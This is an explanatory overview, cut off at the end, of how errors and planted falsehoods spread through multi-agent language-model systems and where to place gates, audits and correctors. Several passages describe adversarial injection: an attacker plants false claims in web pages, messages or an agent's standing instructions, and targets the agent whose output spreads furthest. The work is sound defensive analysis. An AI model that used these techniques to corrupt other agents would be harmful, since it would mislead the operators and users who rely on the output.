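# How errors spread through multi-agent AI systems and where to place human checks and trusted agents

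## Agents, messages and the kinds of check

A multi-agent AI system divides a task among several AI agents, which pass their results to one another as text. An agent here means a language model together with its instructions and tools, such as a web search, a spreadsheet or a code runner. It receives messages and produces messages or actions. Companies use these systems for research, programming and data analysis, partly because several agents can search in parallel and cover more material than a single model can take in at once. But mistakes can spread between agents, because one agent's output becomes part of another's input, and the receiving agent often has nothing to compare a wrong number with. Checking every message would catch many of these mistakes, but few operators have the money or staff to do that, so most have to choose which agents and messages to check.

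### One wrong figure

For example, five agents might prepare a market report on heat pumps. A coordinator splits the client's request between two researchers. Researcher A looks up sales, and researcher B looks up prices and subsidies. An analyst combines their findings, a writer drafts the report, and the coordinator reads the draft and sends it to the client.

Sales rose from 200,000 units to 240,000, or 20%, but Researcher A swaps two digits and reports 420,000. The analyst divides correctly, gets growth of 110%, and recommends that the client double its factory capacity. The writer writes that "sales more than doubled in a year" and leaves out both totals. The coordinator checks length, tone and coverage, finds no problems and sends the report.

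Nobody after researcher A made a new mistake. The arithmetic was right and the prose matched the analysis. The final report no longer contained the figure 420,000, so a reviewer could not find it by searching.

Real products have much the same structure. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, subagents that search in parallel, and a separate agent that adds citations to the finished report. In the company's data, multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) as an ordinary chat, and any further check would add to that.

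### The system as a graph

Such a system can be drawn as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the second agent's context, meaning the text a model receives before it generates its answer. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) both use this convention. The heat pump system has six arrows: from the coordinator to each researcher, from each researcher to the analyst, from the analyst to the writer, and from the writer back to the coordinator.

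That last arrow closes a loop, which makes it awkward to trace an error forward. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loop by giving each call to an agent its own node. The coordinator then appears twice, at the start and at the end, and all arrows run forward in time. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the graph further, with a node for each message, tool result or retrieved document, so that one bad message from an otherwise sound agent has its own node.

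Three patterns, or topologies, recur in the experiments. With five agents they look like this:

| Topology | Who reads whom | Arrows | Steps from one agent to the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent reads only the one before it | 4 | 4 |
| Star | a hub reads four leaves, and each leaf reads the hub | 8 | 2 |
| Mesh | everyone reads everyone | 20 | 1 |

The heat pump system forks at the researchers and is a chain from the analyst onward. An arrow in any of these drawings shows only that text reached an agent, not that the agent relied on it.

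### Where errors come from

Researcher A's swapped digits are an agent's own mistake. Language models also invent facts, lose track of earlier instructions and misread tool output without anyone intending it. Such errors start at one place in the graph, and the other agents may still have correct information.

Suppose instead that the client's brief itself gives sales of 420,000, and that the system passes the brief to all five agents. The agents would then agree on the figure without any of them making a mistake, so their agreement would not be evidence that it is correct. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of such shared errors by running six multi-agent workflows on three of Alibaba's Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when they put factual errors into the input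 that all agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when the error went to a single agent. The most likely reason for the smaller drop is that a correct copy of the information survived elsewhere in the system. Accuracy was far from perfect even without the added errors (one system started at 38%), so the size of these drops may not carry over to stronger systems.

The third source is deliberate falsehood. Someone plants a web page with the figure 420,000 for researcher A to find, or takes control of researcher A outright. Unlike with a random slip, the attacker chooses how the error is worded and where it enters the system. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the language model itself, but can write prompts, documents and messages and aim them at the agent whose output spreads furthest.

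Papers use different terms for the kinds of agent. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates reliable, faulty and adversarial agents. "Byzantine" is the computer-science term for components that may behave in any way, including dishonestly. Wang and colleagues use "malicious agents" to cover hallucinations, tool errors, poisoned sources and hijacked agents, and state that "malicious" implies no intent.

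### Made, adopted, decisive

An error that one agent makes does no harm downstream until another agent relies on it. Xie and colleagues call this step adoption and give a test for it. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold once the claim was removed from its context. The writer in the example adopted the claim by the second criterion, even though its output never mentions 420,000. An analyst who wrote "researcher A gives 420,000, but the trade association's table has 240,000" would have repeated the number without adopting the claim. A search for matching text would therefore miss the writer's error and wrongly flag the analyst.

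The receiving agent can also introduce errors. Ganguly and colleagues distinguish between errors the receiver passes on, errors it corrects, and correct answers it wrongly overrides. Even if researcher A had reported the correct figure of 240,000, the analyst might have changed it to a wrong one.

An adopted error doesn't always spoil the result. If the client had asked only whether sales rose, the report would have correctly answered yes, even though it relied on a false figure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded with that one action corrected and the later steps following from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Researcher A's swapped digits are decisive, but a misspelt manufacturer's name on the same page is not. A study that counts adopted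 errors can therefore report very different numbers from one that counts wrong final answers, even for the same system.

### Four ways to intervene

A **gate** examines a message before the next agent receives it. In the example, software or a second model would check researcher A's 420,000 against the cited table and send the message back. Xie and colleagues built a gate that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It releases claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them. Depending on the setting, undecided claims go forward with a warning tag or are fully verified.

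Full verification of every undecided claim, the strictest setting, used 57,610 tokens per usable, uncorrupted result, compared with 21,227 in the setting that used the fewest. It also lengthened the average run from about 150 to 218 seconds. Even so, a false claim that the researchers presented as an urgent security fix corrupted the final result in 23% of runs on LangGraph, a popular framework.

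Gates also block good work. Xie and colleagues adapted another guard, AGrail, for comparison. It kept the planted error out of the final result in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both free of the error and usable. A gate that stopped every message would score 100% on the first measure.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on a Microsoft product blog, describes a commercial system in which a second model reviews and improves a draft report as the last step before the user sees it. In Microsoft's own tests, with another model as judge, this system scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than the single-model version.

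**Auditing an agent** means inspecting its work, including its sources and tool calls, during the run or afterwards. Other agents may already have used that work, so finding a fault usually leads to a rollback, in which the system discards and redoes whatever depended on the faulty part. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing. A single audit at the end leaves a long record to read and much work to redo, while auditing every agent in every round keeps the repairs small but requires many more audits.

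People audit failed runs thoroughly but slowly. Zhang and colleagues had three experts find the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of the verdicts. The team's best automated methods, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. A wrong verdict leaves the fault in place and causes the system to discard sound work. People can also catch problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents kept choosing web pages written to rank high in search results over academic papers.

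**Grounding an agent** means giving it verified evidence on which to base its answer. Here the operator would give the analyst the official sales table along with the researchers' notes. Grounding adds retrieval and a longer input, so it takes more computation as more agents receive the evidence. Yu and colleagues compared giving evidence to every agent with giving it to one agent that their method selected. Giving it to one agent used 55 to 60% as many tokens. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with a third.

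Grounding fails if the search returns the wrong table, or if the analyst receives the right one and uses researcher A's number anyway. Grounding can also lead the analyst to reject a correct claim, for example when the search returns last year's official table and the claim gives this year's figure.

**Placing a corrector or trusted agent.** A corrector is an agent within the network that holds verified evidence and sends messages that move its neighbours toward the truth over repeated rounds. In the heat pump system, it might be a sixth agent that has the sales table and replies to every draft that contradicts the table. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models an ideal corrector as an agent whose error is always zero, but notes that a real language-model verifier may be wrong. In the same mathematical model, a separate correction signal reaches the other agents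 late. If that signal is both strong enough and late enough, their errors oscillate without settling.

A corrector costs as much as keeping a strong model running throughout. It misses errors that its evidence does not cover, and its own errors spread because other agents treat them as corrections. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) analyses this in a simplified network where agents average their neighbours' views. A stronger pull towards the corrector's view always helps if the corrector is perfect, but if it makes errors, there is a best strength, beyond which it adds more error than it removes.

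A trusted agent is one that the operator assumes no attacker controls. Unlike a corrector, it isn't assumed to fix errors, so a trusted writer that honestly copies the 110% growth rate passes the error on as any other writer would.

### The budget problem

All four interventions use limited resources, sometimes the same ones the work needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this for agents that pass a task along in steps. At each handover, a fixed number of tokens has to cover the summary for the next agent, that agent's own work, the verifier and one retry. In this model, verification helps only if the checked step fails no more often than an unchecked step that could use the verifier's and the retry's tokens for its own work. Whether verification helps therefore depends on more than how many errors the verifier catches.

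The general problem, then, is to choose a set of checks that the budget allows and that most reduces the expected loss. Write C for all the checks on offer, c(i) for the cost of check i, B for the budget, and L(S) for the expected loss when the set S is in place:

choose S ⊆ C to maximise L(∅) − L(S), subject to Σ c(i) ≤ B, summed over the checks i in S.

Here ∅ is the empty set, so L(∅) is the expected loss with no checks. The loss should include the harm done when a check blocks correct work; otherwise a gate that blocks everything would look ideal. Costs can be measured in money, tokens or reviewer minutes.

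Checks that catch some of the same errors save less together than their separate scores suggest, so scoring each one alone is a poor way to decide which to buy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a slip by researcher A ruins 10% of reports and a slip by the analyst ruins another 4%. A gate on researcher A's message catches 80% of A's slips, which saves 8 reports in a hundred. A review of the final draft catches half of all slips and saves 7. Together they save 11 rather than 15, a case of diminishing returns, because the gate has already stopped many of the slips that the review would have caught. Even 11 assumes that the review does as well on the slips the gate let through as on the rest. If both checks consult the same faulty table, they will tend to miss the same errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) centers its model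 on the choice between a cheap test that may share a hidden tool fault and a more expensive independent reviewer.

Nobody can observe L(S) before the system runs, so the published methods use a computable substitute. Itkin gives each corrector its own cost and maximises the drop in a measure of how loosely the network tracks the truth. Wang and colleagues limit the number of audits and minimise "unchecked exposure", a total that counts how long each agent has gone without an audit and how much later work depends on its output. Even a good solution to either problem can be a poor set of checks if the substitute ranks sets of checks differently from the loss the operator cares about.

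## How an error passes from one agent to the next

The usual way to estimate how errors build up over a task is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and the result is right only when every step is, then 0.95^10, or about 60%, of runs succeed. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% moves the point at which the chance of success falls below one half from step 14 to step 69.

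*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, states that this calculation assumes every step has the same chance of being right, whatever happened before it, and that no mistake is ever corrected. The study adds that neither assumption holds for real language models.

### Compounding with repair

Suppose that a correct state still goes wrong with probability 0.05 at each step, but that a wrong state now returns to a correct one with probability 0.20. If w(t) is the share of runs in a wrong state after t steps, then

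w(t+1) = 0.80 × w(t) + 0.05 × (1 − w(t)).

The right-hand side adds the wrong runs that stay wrong to the correct runs that go wrong at this step.

| Steps | Wrong share without repair | Wrong share with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

With repair, the share of wrong runs levels off at 20%. At that level, 4% of all runs go wrong at each step (0.05 × 80%) and another 4% return to a correct state (0.20 × 20%), so the share stops changing. For an error rate q and a repair rate r, the share levels off at q/(q + r).

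The calculation without repair suits a one-pass pipeline in which later agents have nothing to check a claim against. In the heat pump report, the analyst, the writer and the coordinator had only the 420,000 figure for that year's sales, so none of them could have corrected it. Repair becomes possible when a later step adds new evidence, such as the results of running the code through a test suite or an official table that the analyst can open.

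*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for single agents on long tasks. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The steps are therefore not independent. A step can be right in itself and still build on an earlier error, so the 59.6% of software engineering steps that were right after a wrong one were not necessarily repairs. Overall, only 30.5% of runs with a mistake solved their task. The share was 72% in software engineering, where a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the fix. It was 19% in computer use, where agents usually noticed that something was wrong but got much less feedback on how to fix it.

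A repair rate of 0.20 per step may be too high for weaker agents. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from mistakes, reports that in tool-use tasks Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps at some later point in the run, as judged by another model. If a typical error had ten steps left in the run, the repair rate would be only about 0.02 per step. The wrong share after ten steps would then be 37%, only slightly below the 40% without any repair.

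Agents may also fail to correct an error when they have evidence against it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them from the collection that Zhang and colleagues labelled. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the wrong state. These figures show that an agent can have the right table in its context and not use it. They can't supply a value for r, because a language model did the labelling and the sample leaves out runs that recovered fully.

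The levelling off at 20% also depends on every error being reversible. The same team adds a third state for runs that have failed permanently, such as when an agent has already sent a payment. In their example, at each step 3% of clean runs pick up an error and 5% of contaminated runs fail permanently. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Repair only delays permanent failure in this model, because every run eventually reaches it.

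An average can also hide how runs differ. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independent compounding of errors as a baseline for comparison, not an established law, and describes outcomes as tending to be either fine or badly derailed. If 19% of results are wrong, then, it could mean that about a fifth of the tasks almost always fail and the rest rarely do.

### Repairing and spoiling answers

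Another agent's message can give an agent evidence it was missing, or lead it to abandon a correct answer. Sakib and Das (2026) counted both effects in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 14B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, answered 266 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Each model then answered again after receiving the other's reasoning.

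Of the 532 original answers, 66 were wrong and 466 were right. The exchange corrected 51 of the wrong answers (77%) and made 16 of the right ones wrong (3.4%), so accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%. Phi-3, the weaker model, improved most. It corrected 37 of its 45 wrong answers and changed 6 of its 221 right answers to wrong ones. Gemma 2 corrected 14 of its 21 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 245 right answers to wrong ones.

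Even a low spoiling rate can cancel a high repair rate, because there are usually far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. On the networking questions, Gemma 2 repaired 5 of its 9 wrong answers but spoiled 6 of its 89 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.8%. Meta's Llama 3.2 read both models' reasoning and revised answers and chose a final answer. It scored 88.8% on the same questions, lower than Gemma 2 had scored alone. An exchange reduces errors only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. The more accurate an agent already is, the less it can gain, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair.

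These rates come from one exchange between two older models, and errors are easier to spot among four answer options than in free text. More importantly, each model had already worked out an answer before it saw the other's. The analyst in the heat pump example had not worked out its own answer about sales, so it would probably have corrected far fewer errors.

### A contagion model

An agent in a network may read the same false claim in several messages, drop it, and then adopt it again from another agent. Xie and colleagues describe this with a model borrowed from epidemiology, which follows one false claim through successive rounds of messages. Each agent i has a probability s_i(t) of holding the claim in round t. The average of these probabilities over all agents, called the coverage, is the expected share of agents that hold the claim in that round.

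Two numbers determine how the probabilities change. Transmission, β, is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim leads a given reader to adopt it in the next round. Recovery, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether because it forgets it, corrects itself or sees outside evidence.

If agent i reads several others, each of them gets one attempt per round. Agent j's attempt fails with probability 1 − β × s_j(t). The model assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, so the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is

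f_i(t) = 1 − Π_j (1 − β × s_j(t)), taken over the agents j that agent i reads.

With β at 0.37, an agent that reads one source containing the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it. The chance rises to 60% with two such sources and 84% with four. The formula makes the strong assumption that the agent judges each source independently. If the four sources copied the claim from one another and give the same argument for it, an agent that rejects one will probably reject them all, and the formula overstates the chance of adoption.

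The full update has the same form as the calculation with repair:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t).

This model replaces the fixed error rate of 0.05 with f_i(t), which depends on agent i's neighbours, and uses δ as the repair rate. When no agent holds the claim, f_i(t) is zero, so the model describes how an existing error spreads but not how a new one starts.

### When a small error grows

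When few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies. Each agent's probability of holding it in the next round is roughly (1 − δ) times its current probability, plus β times the sum of its neighbours' probabilities. Whether the claim spreads then depends on β, δ and the graph's spectral radius, a single number that summarises the graph.

Simple addition is enough to find the spectral radius. Every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round its new number is the sum of the previous numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. (It is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the table A that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another.) In a five-agent mesh, everyone reads four others, so the numbers go from 1 to 4 to 16, and the spectral radius is 4. In a star with four leaves, the numbers quadruple every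 two rounds, so the spectral radius is 2. In a one-way chain of five agents, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and after five rounds every number is 0, so the spectral radius is 0.

Influence eventually dies out unless it can travel in a loop, and an agent's influence on itself counts as a loop. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studies how models that grade text take on one another's preferences, reports a spectral radius of 1.296 for three different models, although each individual influence was below 1. The paper attributes this to cycles that run through all three models. But the strongest link between two different models was only 0.163, so most of the 1.296 must come from the models' influence on themselves.

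With the spectral radius written as ρ(A), a small error grows in the contagion model when

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by letting five agents exchange messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. The table also lists the spectral radius of each graph.

| Topology | β | δ | Spectral radius | β × spectral radius | Observed coverage in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
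| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

In the mesh, 4β is 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025. If one of the five agents starts with the claim, the model gives an expected coverage of 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. To stop early growth, β would have to fall below 0.025/4, or about 0.006, roughly a sixtieth of its fitted value. Better recovery alone could not stop it, because even if every agent dropped the claim after a single round (δ = 1), new adoptions would at first exceed losses by almost 50%.

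Such precise thresholds may be unreliable. In the fitting experiment, agents passed on a meaningless random codeword, and the team counted an agent as having adopted it once its output contained the exact string. The fitted β therefore measures copying, and agents may copy a harmless code more readily than they accept a doubtful fact. The team also fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve and started all the agents in the model at the same level, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model. The fitted coverage was typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points for the codeword, and by about 17 points when the team fitted the model to records of actual false claims.

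β also seems to depend on the graph. It was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads at most one other, and 0.37 in the mesh, where each reads four. Perhaps each message counts for less when there are more of them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out a related case, in which every sender has a fixed total influence that it divides among its readers. Doubling the number of readers then halves the strength of each link, and the number of connections drops out of the growth condition altogether.

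Their small experiment with six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 can't show which case is realistic. One third of the agents that received a planted falsehood adopted it, whether the sender had two, four or five neighbours. But the prompts gave every source a reliability score, and the model followed those scores in all 420 decisions. The falsehood scored 0.80, and only two of the six private sources scored lower, so the one-third adoption rate resulted from the experiment's design.

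### Why an error can reach the end of a chain

The chain doesn't meet the growth condition. Its spectral radius is zero, so β × ρ(A) can't exceed δ however persuasive the messages are, and the claim should die out. But in the experiment, the claim reached 92% of agents. Backward messages can't explain this, because Xie and colleagues built the chain with four one-way links running forward from the first agent to the fifth.

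The condition describes only the long run. No agent in a chain passes the claim back to the first agent, so once the first agent drops the claim, it never picks it up again, and eventually the same is true of every agent downstream. With δ at 0.005, however, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted five. The claim needed only four successful handovers to reach the last agent. Each attempt had a 0.92 probability of success, so the chance that all four handovers succeeded at the first attempt was 0.92^4, or 72%, and agents that still held the claim could try again in later rounds.

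Niu and colleagues say their own growth condition has similar limits. It usually requires that every agent can reach every other agent, and it does not determine how far an error travels or how much it grows before it fades.

The spectral radius also depends on how the system is drawn. The heat pump graph has two loops of four arrows each, both running through the coordinator, the analyst and the writer, and its spectral radius is about 1.19. Yu and colleagues' convention gives each call to an agent its own node, which removes all loops, so the same system has a spectral radius of 0. For a workflow that runs once and stops, the chance that an error reaches the final output is a more useful measure. Along a single path, this chance is the product of the transmission probabilities. Where several paths meet, the product formula combines them if their errors are independent.

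Return arrows are another reason not to rank systems by spectral radius. Xie and colleagues added them at random between neighbours in the chain, each with probability 0.3. A single return arrow raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, but final coverage in this variant was 82%, lower than in the plain chain.

### Adoption in six frameworks

The same team tested whole systems built with six common frameworks, each with three or four agents. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. In MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. The error reached nearly every agent in the meshes (AutoGen and CAMEL) within three message steps, while in the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT) it advanced one agent at a time. Several of the systems included a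 reviewer agent, which adopted the error too.

These results are probably close to a worst case, because an agent's standing instructions normally carry more authority than a message from another agent. When the researchers put a plainly stated false claim into an ordinary message, it corrupted almost no final results, except in one combination of framework and task, where it corrupted 47%. More persuasive versions corrupted at least three quarters of runs in five frameworks, and between 32% and 52% in CrewAI. Transmission therefore depends on a claim's wording as well as on the network, and a single β for a topology is at best an average over many kinds of message.

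Where the error started also mattered. In the two star-shaped systems, the team planted it either in the hub, which assigns the work, or in one of the workers.

| Framework | Agents reached from the hub | Agents reached from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The contagion model correctly predicts that an error spreads more from the hub than from a worker, but it underestimates the difference. In a star with three workers, it predicts that an error at the hub has about 1.7 times the early effect of an error at a worker, whereas the observed ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. The model uses the same β for every arrow, but the supervisors probably relied on the workers' claims much less than the workers relied on theirs. Capturing that difference would require measuring each agent's response separately. A simpler reason may also be that the worker where the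 error was planted often failed to adopt it. One worker is a quarter of a four-agent system, so a rate of 9.7% implies this unless the count excludes that worker.

The result favours checking the hub's messages if an operator has only one check to place in such a star. It gives less information about how often the hub makes mistakes, and a worker that errs ten times as often as the hub could do as much damage overall.

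### Correcting late

An error is easier to correct early, when less work depends on it. To measure this, Xie and colleagues corrected the planted error at different points in a run and counted the rounds of contaminated material that had built up by then. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

A count of this kind almost inevitably rises with time. It shows how much an operator would have to review or redo, but not whether agents resist a late correction more than an early one. In the heat pump example, correcting researcher A's message early takes one lookup. After the writer has finished, the same correction also requires a new growth rate, recommendation and draft.

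### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues try to correct errors at each handover with a gate that checks messages against already confirmed claims. The table gives averages over three frameworks and all the planted claims. For comparison, it includes a simple self-check in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it. Tokens and seconds are averaged over the runs that ended with a usable, uncorrupted result.

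| Method | Final result free of the planted error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Gate, undecided claims pass with a tag | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Gate, undecided claims from hubs verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Gate, all undecided claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The version of the gate that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Verifying the hubs' undecided claims adds 4 points of protection and takes about 9,600 tokens. Verifying the other agents' undecided claims takes nearly 27,000 tokens and adds 1 more point, a difference that could easily be chance with about 1,080 runs per method. This fits the hub results, but the test used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and a knowledge base that the researchers built for it. A gate with less complete evidence would leave more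 claims undecided.

The gate works mainly by lowering transmission. In LangGraph, the fitted β was 0.42 without the gate, 0.07 with its cheapest version and 0.04 with its strictest. Final coverage was 80%, 18% and 4%, respectively. The growth condition still held with both versions because the fitted recovery was zero, so any positive β exceeded the threshold. The claim could still spread, but too slowly to get far before the run ended. An operator who judged the gate only by whether it stopped early growth would have rejected it, even though it greatly reduced final coverage.

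The gate did little to remove the planted error when it could flag false claims but not block them or send them back. Only 3.1% of runs with this limited gate ended free of the error, against 2.2% of runs with no gate. Runs with the limited gate used almost 35,000 tokens on average, nearly five times as many as runs without a gate.

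## How network structure changes the damage

In the LangGraph and CrewAI runs, an error that started in the hub of a star network reached far more agents than one that started in a leaf. That comparison changes where the error starts but keeps the network fixed. Someone designing a system also needs to know how the same errors spread in different networks, and the studies closest to this question have conflicting results. One often quoted figure is that errors grow 17-fold when agents work without a coordinator, but a study from October 2026 reports that the shape of the network makes almost no difference to what a group of agents ends up believing.

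### Two measures of amplification

The 17-fold figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The team tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four multi-agent arrangements, for a total of 260 combinations.

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote |
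| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three agents and cross-checks their work, for up to five rounds |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds, and everyone reads everyone |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly |

Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget, so a team of three agents had to share the computing that a single agent could use alone.

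The study contains two amplification factors. The task-level factor compares failure rates. If P is the share of tasks solved, then

task-level factor = (1 − P for the team) / (1 − P for the single agent).

If a single agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and a team fails 60, the team's failure rate is 1.2 times the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The figure of 17 comes from the trace-level factor, which the team describes as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the run logs. A single agent counts as 1. Independent agents score 17.2, decentralised ones 7.8, hybrid ones 5.1 and centralised ones 4.4. The description doesn't include a formula, so nobody else can recompute the factor from it.

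It also fits the independent agents badly. They exchanged no messages, had no coordination failures by the study's own count, and took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Their rate of factual errors was just 4.6% higher than a single agent's, so the 17.2 doesn't measure the number of wrong answers. In the three arrangements with some form of cross-checking, factual errors were 22.7% lower on average.

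The trace-level factor also didn't predict success once the team had accounted for the other differences between arrangements (p = 0.66, so chance alone would often produce an effect of that size). The test was unlikely to detect an effect because each arrangement has a single value of the factor for every task, so the factor can't be separated from everything else that distinguishes, say, a debate from an orchestrator. The one exception was that arrangements with a high factor did relatively worse on tasks that a single agent already handled well.

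The trace-level factor can therefore be used at most to rank these particular arrangements. The task-level factor has a clear meaning and can help a reader choose an arrangement for similar tasks on an equal budget. But it doesn't isolate the spread of errors, because the researchers planted no errors and a team can also fail when each member runs out of budget before finishing its part.

### The same arrangement on different tasks

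The factor varies much more between tasks than the range of 1.1 to 1.3 suggests. The average success rates published by Kim and colleagues imply the following factors for five of the six task sets. A value below 1 means the team failed less often than the single agent.

| Task | Single-agent success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
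| Web research | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Office work | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

Failures varied much more between rows than between columns. In each row, the centralised arrangement had 11 to 18% fewer failures than the independent one, a useful gain but much smaller than the fourfold difference between 17.2 and 4.4. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, independent agents did better, solving 35.0% compared with 27.8% for centralised ones. Each model attempted only 20 command-line tasks and 20 software repairs, so any single result on either set is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

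Judging from the run logs, the task seems to matter so much because only some tasks split into parts that agents can work on at once. A question about a merger splits into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third job was necessary. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have spent on the task.

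An orchestrator also catches some kinds of error better than others. Agents working alone left out necessary context in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator. Numerical errors that built up through rounding or unit conversion fell only from 21–24% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in the hybrid arrangement. Researcher A's swapped digits in the heat pump example resemble a numerical error more than an omission, so an orchestrator would be a weak safeguard against them.

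These rankings may not hold for newer models. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement in 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. They then applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the web research tasks. The formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. Independent agents again did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), but slightly better with both Gemini models. The finding that extra agents help less when a single agent already succeeds often, with a threshold at about 45%, is more durable. It was the only one of the study's main patterns to hold up under both of its stricter statistical checks.

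### Planting a faulty agent

A cleaner way to study how errors spread is to make one agent faulty on purpose and compare the system's performance with and without the fault. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

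The systems were organized as a chain, a flat group whose members talk to one another, or a hierarchy in which one agent directs others that also talk among themselves. The faulty agent reduced performance by 5.5% in the hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. These figures are out of date because the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The comparison also relied on ready-made systems with different prompts and roles, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to structure.

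The design is still useful because it separates how well a structure performs when nothing is wrong from how much performance it loses when one member is faulty. The task-level factor combines these two quantities. A chain could perform better than another structure on a task when nothing is wrong, yet lose more when one member is faulty.

### Networks that agents build themselves

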